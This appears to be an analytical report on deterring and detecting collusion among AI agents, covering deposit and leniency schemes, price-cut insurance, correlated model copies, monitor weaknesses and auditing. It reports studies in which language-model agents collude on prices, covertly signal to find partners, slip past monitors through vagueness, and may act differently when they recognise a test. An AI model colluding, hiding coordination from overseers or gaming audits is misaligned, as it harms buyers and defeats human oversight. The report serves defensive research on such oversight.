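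Leniency works largely by making members confess for fear that others will confess first. Suppose each member expects to gain 100 if the coalition survives and to lose 200 if somebody else exposes it, and that confessing first brings immunity but no reward. A member then does better by confessing if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one third. In a pair, each member would have to think the other at least 33% likely to confess. In a coalition of five, it is enough to think each of the other four 10% likely to confess, and in a coalition of fifty, to think each of the other 49 about 0.8% likely. This illustrative calculation treats the members' decisions as independent. Any chance that the monitor finds the coalition by itself reduces the suspicion needed.

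But if the members trust one another completely and don't expect the monitor to catch them, immunity alone gives them no reason to confess. Only a reward larger than the gain from collusion would tempt them. Idowu and colleagues cite US financial regulation, where paying informants a share of the fines seems to have produced substantially more high-quality tips.

Leniency also assumes that a colluder knows it is colluding. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned a collusive policy in training without any internal representation of collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess. This is a serious problem when pricing algorithms collude tacitly, because they may have learned only which prices are profitable.

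### Protecting the seller that cuts its price

A pricing algorithm can break with a cartel by charging less, without confessing, but the price war that would follow deters it. Banerjee (2023), in *A Mechanism for Destabilizing Cartels*, proposes that the platform on which the sellers trade should insure any seller against that price war if it cuts its price.

In Banerjee's example, sellers A and B would charge $5 and $5.50 under competition, but they collude and charge $8 and $8.50. A then breaks the agreement by cutting its price to $6, and sells 20 units for $120. B retaliates by dropping its price to $5.50. The platform asks A to match that price, and A now sells only 10 units, for $55. The platform pays A $6.50 per unit, or $65, which restores its revenue to $120. Because A makes fewer units, its costs are lower and its profit is higher than when it cheated.

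Banerjee calls this the two-stage price drop rule because the platform pays only after two price drops, first the cheat's and then the retaliation. To limit the cost, the insured seller must keep its price within the range its punishers charge and may not sell more than it did when it cheated. Every seller wants to be the first to cut its price, because the first gets both the extra sales and the insurance. Banerjee proves that, within a broad class of cartel strategies, the only stable outcome is that all sellers switch to competitive prices as soon as the platform announces the rule. The platform then never has to pay, because no seller retaliates.

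The result holds for any number of sellers and any discount factor, because the rule removes the future punishment that made sellers' patience matter. The platform can apply the rule without knowing whether a cartel exists, using only each seller's prices and quantities, so its work grows in proportion to the number of sellers.

In practice the rule may be harder to run in a large market. Banerjee's model keeps costs constant, but real sellers cut prices for innocent reasons. If each seller independently did so in 1% of periods, at least one of ten sellers would cut prices in about 10% of periods, and at least one of a hundred in 63%. Innocent cuts would therefore often follow one another, and the platform could owe top-ups where there had been no cartel. Software that learns only from its own experience may not respond to the announcement, because it never encounters a top-up unless the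 platform pays one.

Some platforms may also not want to break up cartels. If sellers use several platforms, the cartel can punish a member who cheats by using a platform that offers no insurance. Banerjee suggests that one platform could also cover losses on the others, but sellers might not believe it has enough money to do so.

### Paying the informer with the others' deposits

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for robots and other agents that act in the physical world, where a monitor can easily mistake collusion for a slipped grip or a sensor error. Each agent pays a deposit D when it joins and gets it back if it leaves with a clean record. The first member of a coalition of k to file a valid report on the rest receives the deposits of the other k − 1.

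Reporting pays better than colluding if

(k − 1) × D ≥ what one member earns by colluding.

Liu and colleagues work out the worst case, in which the colluders take all M tasks in the system and divide them equally. If each task brings a profit u, each of the k colluders earns M × u/k, so the deposit has to be at least M × u/(k × (k − 1)). The required deposit is largest for a pair, at half the profit from all the tasks, which Liu and colleagues give as the general bound. If colluders can also get paid for work they skip, u has to be the full payment for a task.

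The next table applies their condition to the same three kinds of prize as the earlier table of sanctions. The figures are illustrative calculations.

| Members k | Deposit if the prize is 100 in total | Deposit if the prize is 50 per member | Deposit if the prize is 25 × k per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 26 |

The required deposit falls in every column as the group grows, even when each member gains more from a larger group, because each new member adds its own deposit to the informer's reward. With a monitor that had a constant 10% chance of catching the coalition, the sanction rose to 11,250 for fifty members when each member gained more from a larger group.

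As with sanctions, the deposit has to be large enough for the smallest coalition that can do the damage, which can be expensive in a large population. If the number of tasks grows in proportion to the number of agents, the bound of half the total profit is five times an agent's expected profit with ten agents and 500 times with a thousand. The bound grows this way because it is based on the assumption that two agents could take everyone's work. If the system prevented any agent from doing more than twice its normal share, a deposit of twice the expected profit would be enough at any population size.

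The proof that every rational agent will report wrongly assumes that a reporter always collects the full reward, when the scheme pays only the first reporter. If all k members report at once and each is equally likely to be first, a reporter wins k − 1 deposits with probability 1/k and otherwise loses its own, so on average it breaks even. Reporting is still the better choice, because a member that stays silent is certain to lose its deposit.

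The other assumptions are harder to repair. The system's manager must be honest and able to verify reports, and the contracts that hold the money must be secure. Each agent must also pursue its own profit, because an agent that cares only about the coalition's success will not report it for a deposit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may be less effective against irrational or malicious agents and where colluders have strong ways to coordinate outside the system.

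Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation with ten agents, where each completed task paid 100. With no deposit and no randomness in the models' output, all the agents colluded. Collusion fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000 among agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at 2,000 among those running on DeepSeek-V3.2. With more randomness, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero in all three models tested. There was also a small physical test with two robot arms and a robot car. Before the scheme applied, the car offered the highest bidder its help in blocking an arm. Under the scheme, the models avoided collusion, and several volunteered to report it.

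Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000 and say that this agrees with their theory. But the simulation had 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, so the deposit their proof requires could be as high as 50,000, depending on what the work costs. The models therefore gave up collusion at deposits far below the required level. The real gains from collusion may have been much smaller than in the worst case, or the models may have responded to the announced penalty without calculating whether collusion was still profitable.

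The simulation is also weak evidence about whether members of larger coalitions are more willing to report one another. Liu and colleagues varied the coalition from two to five members, and the rate of completed tasks returned to its normal 70.5% each time. But those runs had a whistleblower built in, so they show only what happens after someone reports.

### False reports

An agent could accuse innocent competitors to collect their deposits. Liu and colleagues therefore make the reporter put down a second deposit, equal to the first, which it loses if the report is false. Besides considering the reporter's evidence, the manager watches whether the accused go on to do what the reporter predicted. In the simulation, agents that filed false reports ended up with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest ones.

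Liu and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large deposit makes false reports unprofitable, but the reward consists of the same deposits, so raising them increases the possible gain and loss in the same proportion. By their formula, an agent that falsely accuses one other agent profits on average if the manager believes it more than 50% of the time. That threshold falls to 20% if it accuses four agents and 2% if it accuses 49, so false reports against large groups are the most tempting. One remedy is to require a reporting deposit for each agent accused, which would keep the threshold at 50% for any group size, though an honest agent might not be able to afford to report a large coalition.

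Checking reports also takes effort. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may support their accusations with summaries or probabilities that are hard to verify, and that processing false reports could overwhelm the system. If only 0.1% of 10,000 agents filed a false report in each period, checking those ten reports would use up all ten of the monitor's investigations in the earlier example. A true report makes the search much easier, because the monitor learns who the suspects are and what they are about to do. But someone still has to recognise the collusion when it happens, so Liu and colleagues go too far in calling their approach detection-free.

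The monitor could wait for a second witness before it acts, but that brings back the problem of waiting in a worse form. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) studies a game in which volunteers take a loss even if too few others come forward. Similarly, when two reports are necessary, a lone reporter takes a loss and achieves nothing, so if everyone expects the others to stay silent, nobody has a reason to report. Rewarding only the first reporter gives the second no reason to confirm the story. Sharing the reward among all who report, as in that paper, at least gives both a reason to come forward.

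### Retaliation

Colluders can demand deposits too. Liu and colleagues calculate that a coalition can compensate its members for a betrayal if each member deposits more than (k − 1) × D and forfeits it for reporting. At D = 1,000, each member must deposit over 1,000 in a pair, 4,000 in a group of five and 49,000 in a group of fifty, so large coalitions would find it hard to raise the money. Without deposits, colluders can still exclude an informer from later schemes. Idowu and colleagues note that this threat is strongest when agents deal with each other over a long period.

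The proposed remedy is to keep reporters anonymous. A reporter signs its message with a ring signature, which proves that a group member sent it without revealing which one, and receives its reward at a one-time address. It also publicly loses its original deposit like the other colluders, and gets the money back as part of the reward. When Liu and colleagues removed this protection at a deposit of 1,000, collusion among the DeepSeek agents rose from 63% to 85%.

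Anonymity protects informers best in large coalitions, because the colluders know that a report probably came from one of them. If it did, the betrayed partner in a pair knows who reported, while a member of a group of five has four suspects and a member of a group of fifty has 49. Liu and colleagues put the chance of identifying the reporter among ten agents at 10%, but that is right only for an outsider.

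Even perfect anonymity may not be enough to make an agent report if the coalition's agreement destroys every member's deposit as soon as anyone is punished. A member that reports would lose its deposit even if nobody identified it, so it will stay silent if the deposit is larger than the reward. The agreement is risky for the colluders because they would also lose all their deposits if the monitor caught them without a report.

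### Reports filed for the reward

An agent might join a coalition, take its share of the profit and then report the others. Liu and colleagues rule this out by paying nothing for reports that arrive after the collusion has begun to cause damage. But a coalition that gets that far no longer has to fear informers. A price cartel does damage from its first sale, so almost any report on it would come too late. Idowu and colleagues propose a less strict scheme, ranked leniency, in which a late report still earns something.

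Agents could also take turns to collude and report each other, a danger that Idowu and colleagues mention. Whether this pays depends on where the money comes from. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the reward consists of the colluders' own deposits, so a group that stages a report only moves money among its members. Banerjee's top-ups come from the platform, and sellers could try to earn them by staging two small price cuts. Banerjee argues that the seller receiving the top-ups would have no reason to share them, because no court would enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law. That argument may not help when one company owns both sellers, since it collects the money either way.

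Under the deposit scheme, an agent can profit by recruiting others into a plan and then reporting them. At D = 1,000, it earns 1,000 for reporting one recruit and 49,000 for reporting 49, so it gains by recruiting as many as possible first. Idowu and colleagues advise setting rewards high enough to break up coalitions but not so high that whistleblowing becomes the most profitable activity in the system. If colluders split a fixed prize of 100 equally, an informer needs slightly more than 50 to betray one partner, but only slightly more than 2 to betray 49. A scheme could therefore confiscate every colluder's deposit but pay the informer the same reward whatever the size of the group, which would remove the reason to recruit more victims.

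## Which properties of software agents change the answer?

The deposit scheme works only if each member wants its own money back, and the formulas for exposure and reporting assume that members act independently. Human cartels fit both assumptions reasonably well, but a thousand copies of one language model may fit neither. Their operator can also restart or replace any copy at almost no cost. However, the monitor can copy, pause and rerun the agents it suspects, which no competition authority can do with the members of a human cartel.

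### How many independent agents are a hundred copies?

Suppose a monitor averages one score from each of n agents, and any two agents' scores have a correlation of r on average. The result is as noisy as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

fully independent scores. This is the effective number of independent agents, and the formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. A hundred agents count as about 9 at r = 0.1 and about 2 at r = 0.5. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, so even ten thousand agents count as fewer than 10 at r = 0.1.

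Most measurements of r come from panels of language models that grade text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on language questions that 100 people had also answered. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) reported correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges. At those correlations, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges.

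These figures describe grading errors by different models, not decisions to collude. Copies of one model are presumably more alike, but they can still behave differently. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a hundred agents ran on the same model, yet some cheated, some reported the cheating, and most noticed nothing.

A small correlation between agents' scores can ruin a pooled test. In the earlier example with 1,000 colluders among 10,000 agents, adding up all the scores detected the coalition more than 99% of the time. With a correlation of 0.01, the noise in the sum would be ten times as large and the chance of detection would fall to about 3%. A software update that makes every copy slightly more talkative could cause such a correlation. The monitor can subtract the shared change if it has some copies it knows are honest.

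### When one miss means many

The effective number can't replace k in the exposure formula, 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, because exposure depends on how the monitor's misses cluster. Suppose the monitor can't detect half of all methods of colluding, and has a 10% chance of catching each member when the coalition uses one of the others. The average chance of catching a member is still 5%, and the correlation between catching one member and catching another is only about 0.05. The illustrative calculations in the next table compare this case with independent detection, using the earlier formula for the required sanction.

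| Members k | Exposure, independent | Exposure, shared blind spot | Sanction if each member gains 25 × k, independent | The same sanction with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 463 | 476 |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 428 | 485 |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 373 | 518 |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 104 | 1,263 |

The blind spot has little effect on a pair, but it limits the chance of exposure to 50%, however large the coalition. The required sanction therefore rises with coalition size, whereas it would fall without the blind spot.

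Reporting has a similar problem. We calculated earlier that if each member of a coalition of fifty has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 64%. That still holds for copies of one model if each decides independently, which is possible because language models choose their words partly at random. But the 2% may instead be the chance that the model is the kind that reports at all, in which case fifty copies are no more likely to produce a report than one.

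Correlation between copies also changes the race to confess. A copy that leans towards silence has reason to expect the others to stay silent, so the race may never start. But if something pushes one copy towards confessing, that copy can expect the others to confess too, and the coalition may collapse at once.

### Why copies may not betray each other

In the cartel models, a member can cheat while the others stay loyal. An agent that knows its rival runs on the same language model may conclude that the rival will make the same choice, so it can't expect to cheat alone. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples per decision. With no information about the other player, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

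The researchers then gave each model a score for how similar the other player was to it. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

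This kind of reasoning could remove much of the protection that large markets have against cartels. Take the market from earlier in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, and suppose that when one member undercuts the cartel, each of the others independently does the same with probability b. The cheat then expects to share the market, so cheating is worth less. The condition for a stable cartel changes from δ ≥ 1 − 1/n to

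δ ≥ 1 − b / (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ).

In an illustrative calculation for a cartel of 100, the required discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.90 at b = 0.1, and to 0.50 at b = 0.5. It never exceeds 1 − b, however many members join. This result applies only if members treat their own choice as evidence about the others' choices.

Cooperation in large groups seems harder than the calculation implies. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, similarity produced much less cooperation in a game with more than two players. Their theoretical guarantee also weakens as the number of players, n, grows. A stable outcome falls short of the best symmetric one by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs, which is 5% for two players but 37% for ten when b = 0.95.

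Some models also cooperated for bad reasons. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when told that the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. A colluder might therefore recruit partners by falsely claiming to be similar to them. A platform can make this harder by not revealing which models the other agents use and by warning agents that such claims may be false.

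The models' reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about joint welfare, so this isn't evidence of a shared goal. Copies that do share a goal have no reason to cheat or inform on one another, but sanctions can still deter them if the losses harm that goal. Such a coalition is like the company that deployed all ten colluders in the earlier example, where a total fine of 149 was enough to deter collusion. Removing agents that the coalition can easily replace would achieve much less.

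Copies of the same model don't necessarily share a goal. Keppo and colleagues' five sellers were copies of one model, but each pursued its own profit and they failed to settle on a price. Many of DeepMind's whistleblowers reported copies of themselves. An operator can therefore preserve some incentive for copies to betray each other by giving them separate tasks and judging each on its own results.

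### Finding a willing partner

Before agents can collude, they have to find out who is willing. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad et al., 2026) put two agents with a hidden role into a simulated workplace chat with one, three or five ordinary colleagues. Neither was told whether anyone else shared its role. Each could privately name one suspected partner within 15 rounds, and they succeeded only if they named each other. The study ran 30 trials for each model and group size.

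| Share of trials in which the two agents found each other | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without guidance | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with guidance | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1, with guidance | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Without guidance on how to signal, Claude and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. Gemini's success rate fell as the group grew from three agents to seven, but the rate expected from random guessing fell faster, so Gemini went from about three times that rate to 13 times. Each group had only two willing agents, so their share shrank as the group grew. If the share of willing agents stays the same as a population grows, finding a partner may not get harder.

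In these trials, ordinary colleagues were instructed to flag suspicious behaviour, but none ever raised a suspicion in the chat. This held even during recruitment, which was expected to be dangerous for a coalition because it exposes members before they have gained anything. Automated monitors that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary agents caught between 17% and 45% of Gemini's unguided successes, and between 27% and 54% when given a description of the typical strategies.

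In a separate game, Kaushik and colleagues had a model punish attempts to collude. It recognised 81% to 99% of vague invitations as attempts to collude, but punished them less than open ones because the sender could deny the meaning. Vagueness therefore reduced the sanction more than the chance of detection. Even the maximum penalty could not have deterred a successful pair, because it fell only on the sender, who still kept 45 points, compared with 40 for staying out. A monitor that scales the sanction to the strength of the evidence may encourage vague invitations. It would do better to treat a vague invitation as a reason to inspect the agents' private records.

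### Sanctions on agents that can be replaced

Banning an agent costs its operator only as much as launching a replacement. If a new identity costs 10, no sanction on the agent alone can cost the operator more than 10, but deterring a pair in the earlier example required a sanction of 463 for each member. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters shifted. They call it a fundamental open question when a modified agent becomes a new one.

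Resets also weaken the other parts of an enforcement scheme. An agent that can erase its record gains little from leniency, and penalties that rise with repeated violations return to their lowest level. The monitor may also lose the history it needs to combine weak evidence from several periods.

Some proposals would make configurations easier to identify. Idowu and colleagues suggest that anyone deploying an openly available model could be required to disclose its fine-tuning, system prompts and adapter weights (small add-on files that modify a model). *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes a certificate that is tied to a fixed prompt template and would become void if someone fine-tuned the model, altered its activations or added a system prompt. A platform could also identify exact copies by computing a checksum, a short code derived from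 a model's files, but any change to the parameters would produce a different code. An identifier therefore needs to name the principal as well as the configuration, so that there is still someone to sanction after the agent has changed.

Platforms can also discourage agents from switching identities, for example by requiring an entry deposit. Another option is a trust score, which Idowu and colleagues suggest using to decide which agents get high-value work. If every newcomer starts with a low score, an agent that abandons its old identity will have a harder time getting that work, but so will honest newcomers. Low starting scores also conflict with Idowu and colleagues' advice to keep bringing in new agents to disrupt cartels.

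They also recommend changing the names agents see for each other, so that colluders can't form lasting partnerships. The platform can still keep stable identities if it privately records which agent and principal are behind each name.

A monitor that finds one colluding copy may have reason to suspend every agent with the same configuration. As a deterrent, this has the usual weakness of collective punishment. It makes more sense as a recall of a faulty product, which prevents harm even if it deters no agent. A mistaken recall does more harm when more copies are in use.

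### Telling agents that someone is watching

Becker's condition depends on the probability of detection an agent expects, so announcing a monitor might deter collusion even if detection doesn't improve. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested this on two sellers running on a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Their prompts said the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both. Each result in the table is an average over 20 runs of 300 rounds. A value of 0 means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means the highest joint profit.

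| What the prompt said about monitoring | Told to maximise profit | Also given a hint to collude | Also told to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Behaviour monitored | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Thoughts monitored | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Both monitored | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The margins of error run from about 0.10 to 0.23, so most of these differences could be chance. The clearest change was in the wrong direction, from 0.32 to 0.62 when sellers with a hint to collude were told that someone was monitoring their thoughts. The warnings also made little difference to how collusive the sellers' written reasoning looked to other models.

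Actual fines did little in the same market. The language model that set the fines had instructions to keep them small, and they took about 4% of the sellers' profit. Without fines, the sellers earned about 23% more than under competition, so fines this small let them keep most of that gain. With three sellers, average collusion was higher with fines than without, although the margins of error overlap.

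A more capable model may respond better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 when the prompt only told it to maximise profit, and 0.00 when the prompt also told it to avoid collusion. That test used an instruction instead of a warning about monitoring, so it doesn't show that the threat of detection would deter the model. Given the same instruction, the small model raised its prices and earned less, which hurt both buyers and sellers.

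An announcement can also make detection harder. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor missed 13% of attempts without an announcement and 29% with one, so the announcement would have to cut the number of attempts by more than 55% to reduce undetected collusion. Nothing in the DeepSeek results suggests such a large effect, although recalibrating the monitor would make the required cut smaller.

### What a monitor can do with software

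A monitor with saved copies of the agents and their environment can approximately rerun an episode of suspected collusion, which a competition authority can't do with a cartel's meeting. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying the episode under different conditions, for example with a communication channel disrupted, to see whether the coordination persists. If the agents still choose the same price when they can't exchange messages, the messages probably weren't the cause.

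*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* used replay to find when collusion grew. The researchers saved every round of ten 300-round runs with two sellers, then simulated ten continuations of ten rounds from each saved point. They compared expected profits to find the 50 largest shifts towards collusion and the 50 largest towards competition. The continuations totalled about 300,000 rounds, which is practical for a small model but could require a lot of computation for agents whose records run to millions of words.

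Repeated tests can make up for a weak detector. If one test catches a colluder 5% of the time, 60 independent tests would catch it at least once 95% of the time. But at a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, 45% of innocent agents would also fail at least once, so the monitor has to require several failures or a stronger result. Varying the situation is also more useful than repeating the same test, because repeated results tend to be correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies Kish's formula to repeated judgments. By that formula, 60 tests with a correlation of 0.1 between them give about as much information as nine independent ones.

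A monitor with complete logs can still misread them. The same researchers identified the shifts towards collusion, then measured how the model's activations differed between the two groups of moments. They added this difference to the activations, or subtracted it, while the sellers were choosing prices. The average price ranged from $1.49, close to the competitive price of $1.47, to $1.77. Seven language-model judges that read the sellers' reasoning couldn't reliably tell the collusive runs from the competitive ones, so a monitor should check prices as well as reasoning.

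The same technique could help an operator suppress collusion, but the operator may have to apply it to most sellers in the market. In tests with three sellers, it worked when the researchers altered two or all of them, but altering only one had no statistically significant effect.

### Auditing models instead of agents

If 10,000 agents run on 20 configurations, the monitor can test the configurations instead of every agent. About 300 test runs with no misbehavior are enough to be 95% confident that a configuration misbehaves less than 1% of the time. Testing all 20 configurations therefore takes about 6,000 runs, and that number stays the same if the same configurations run a million agents.

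This saving has a limit, because a collusion rate that is acceptable in a small population may not be acceptable in a large one. Suppose a single configuration runs every agent, and the monitor wants to be 95% confident that fewer than ten agents would collude in a given situation. The monitor needs about 3,000 test runs without collusion for 10,000 agents, and 300,000 for a million. The number of tests then grows in proportion to the population, as it would with individual audits, although automated tests in one place may still be much cheaper.

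Test results carry over from one copy to another only if the copies face similar situations. Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of one model, but many joined only after one of them announced a working way in. Auditing a fresh copy that morning would have revealed little about how copies that had read the message would behave. Long-term memory, different tools and private instructions create the same problem. The monitor should also sample live agents and test copies of them with their current memory intact.

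Agents can also behave differently in mixed groups than among copies of themselves, so *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* recommends testing them with a diverse set of partners, including known colluders. Testing every pairing of 20 configurations, including each with itself, takes 210 tests, and testing groups of three takes many more.

Agents may also recognise that they are being tested and compete honestly until the test is over. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently in emissions tests. It suggests checking a model's activations for signs that it has recognised the test. If all copies of a model recognise the same test, even thousands of clean runs are no evidence that they will compete honestly afterwards.

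### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Using a language model as the monitor creates another source of correlation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of two models by comparing their rate of agreement with the rate expected of unrelated models with the same accuracy. All nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

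The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the data come from multiple-choice tests, so the trend may not hold for detecting collusion. If it does, using more capable models as monitors won't automatically make monitoring more independent.

Kaushik and colleagues tested more directly whether a monitor from another model family catches more collusion, and the results were mixed. Among monitors that read the full conversation, a Gemini monitor caught 22% of the unguided Gemini pairs that had found each other, while a Claude monitor caught 38%. When the Gemini agents had guidance on how to signal, the Gemini monitor caught 82% and the Claude monitor 78%. Using a monitor from another family may therefore help with some kinds of collusion but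 not others.

A second monitor is much less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example of five colluders among 10,000 agents, requiring two independent flags raised the share of guilty agents among those flagged from 4% to 80%. If the two monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.21, as among the judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, that share would be only about 17%. At Kohli's figure of 0.39, it would be about 10%. Unanimity in a larger panel can also mislead. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right about 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. Any advantage the whole panel had over its best member was small enough to be chance.

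### What diversity costs the auditor

Keppo and colleagues found that mixing different models can make collusion harder. Mixing also makes a single blind spot less likely to affect every agent. But each new configuration needs its own tests, and the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of configurations. Idowu and colleagues recommend rotating model versions to disrupt partnerships, but this also makes earlier audits out of date.

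Models from different brands may not be independent enough to justify this cost. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. An operator considering five models should therefore measure how often the models make the same mistakes before paying to audit 15 pairings. Diversifying the monitors may be cheaper, because a few monitors can watch many agents and the operator can compare their errors on one set of known cases.
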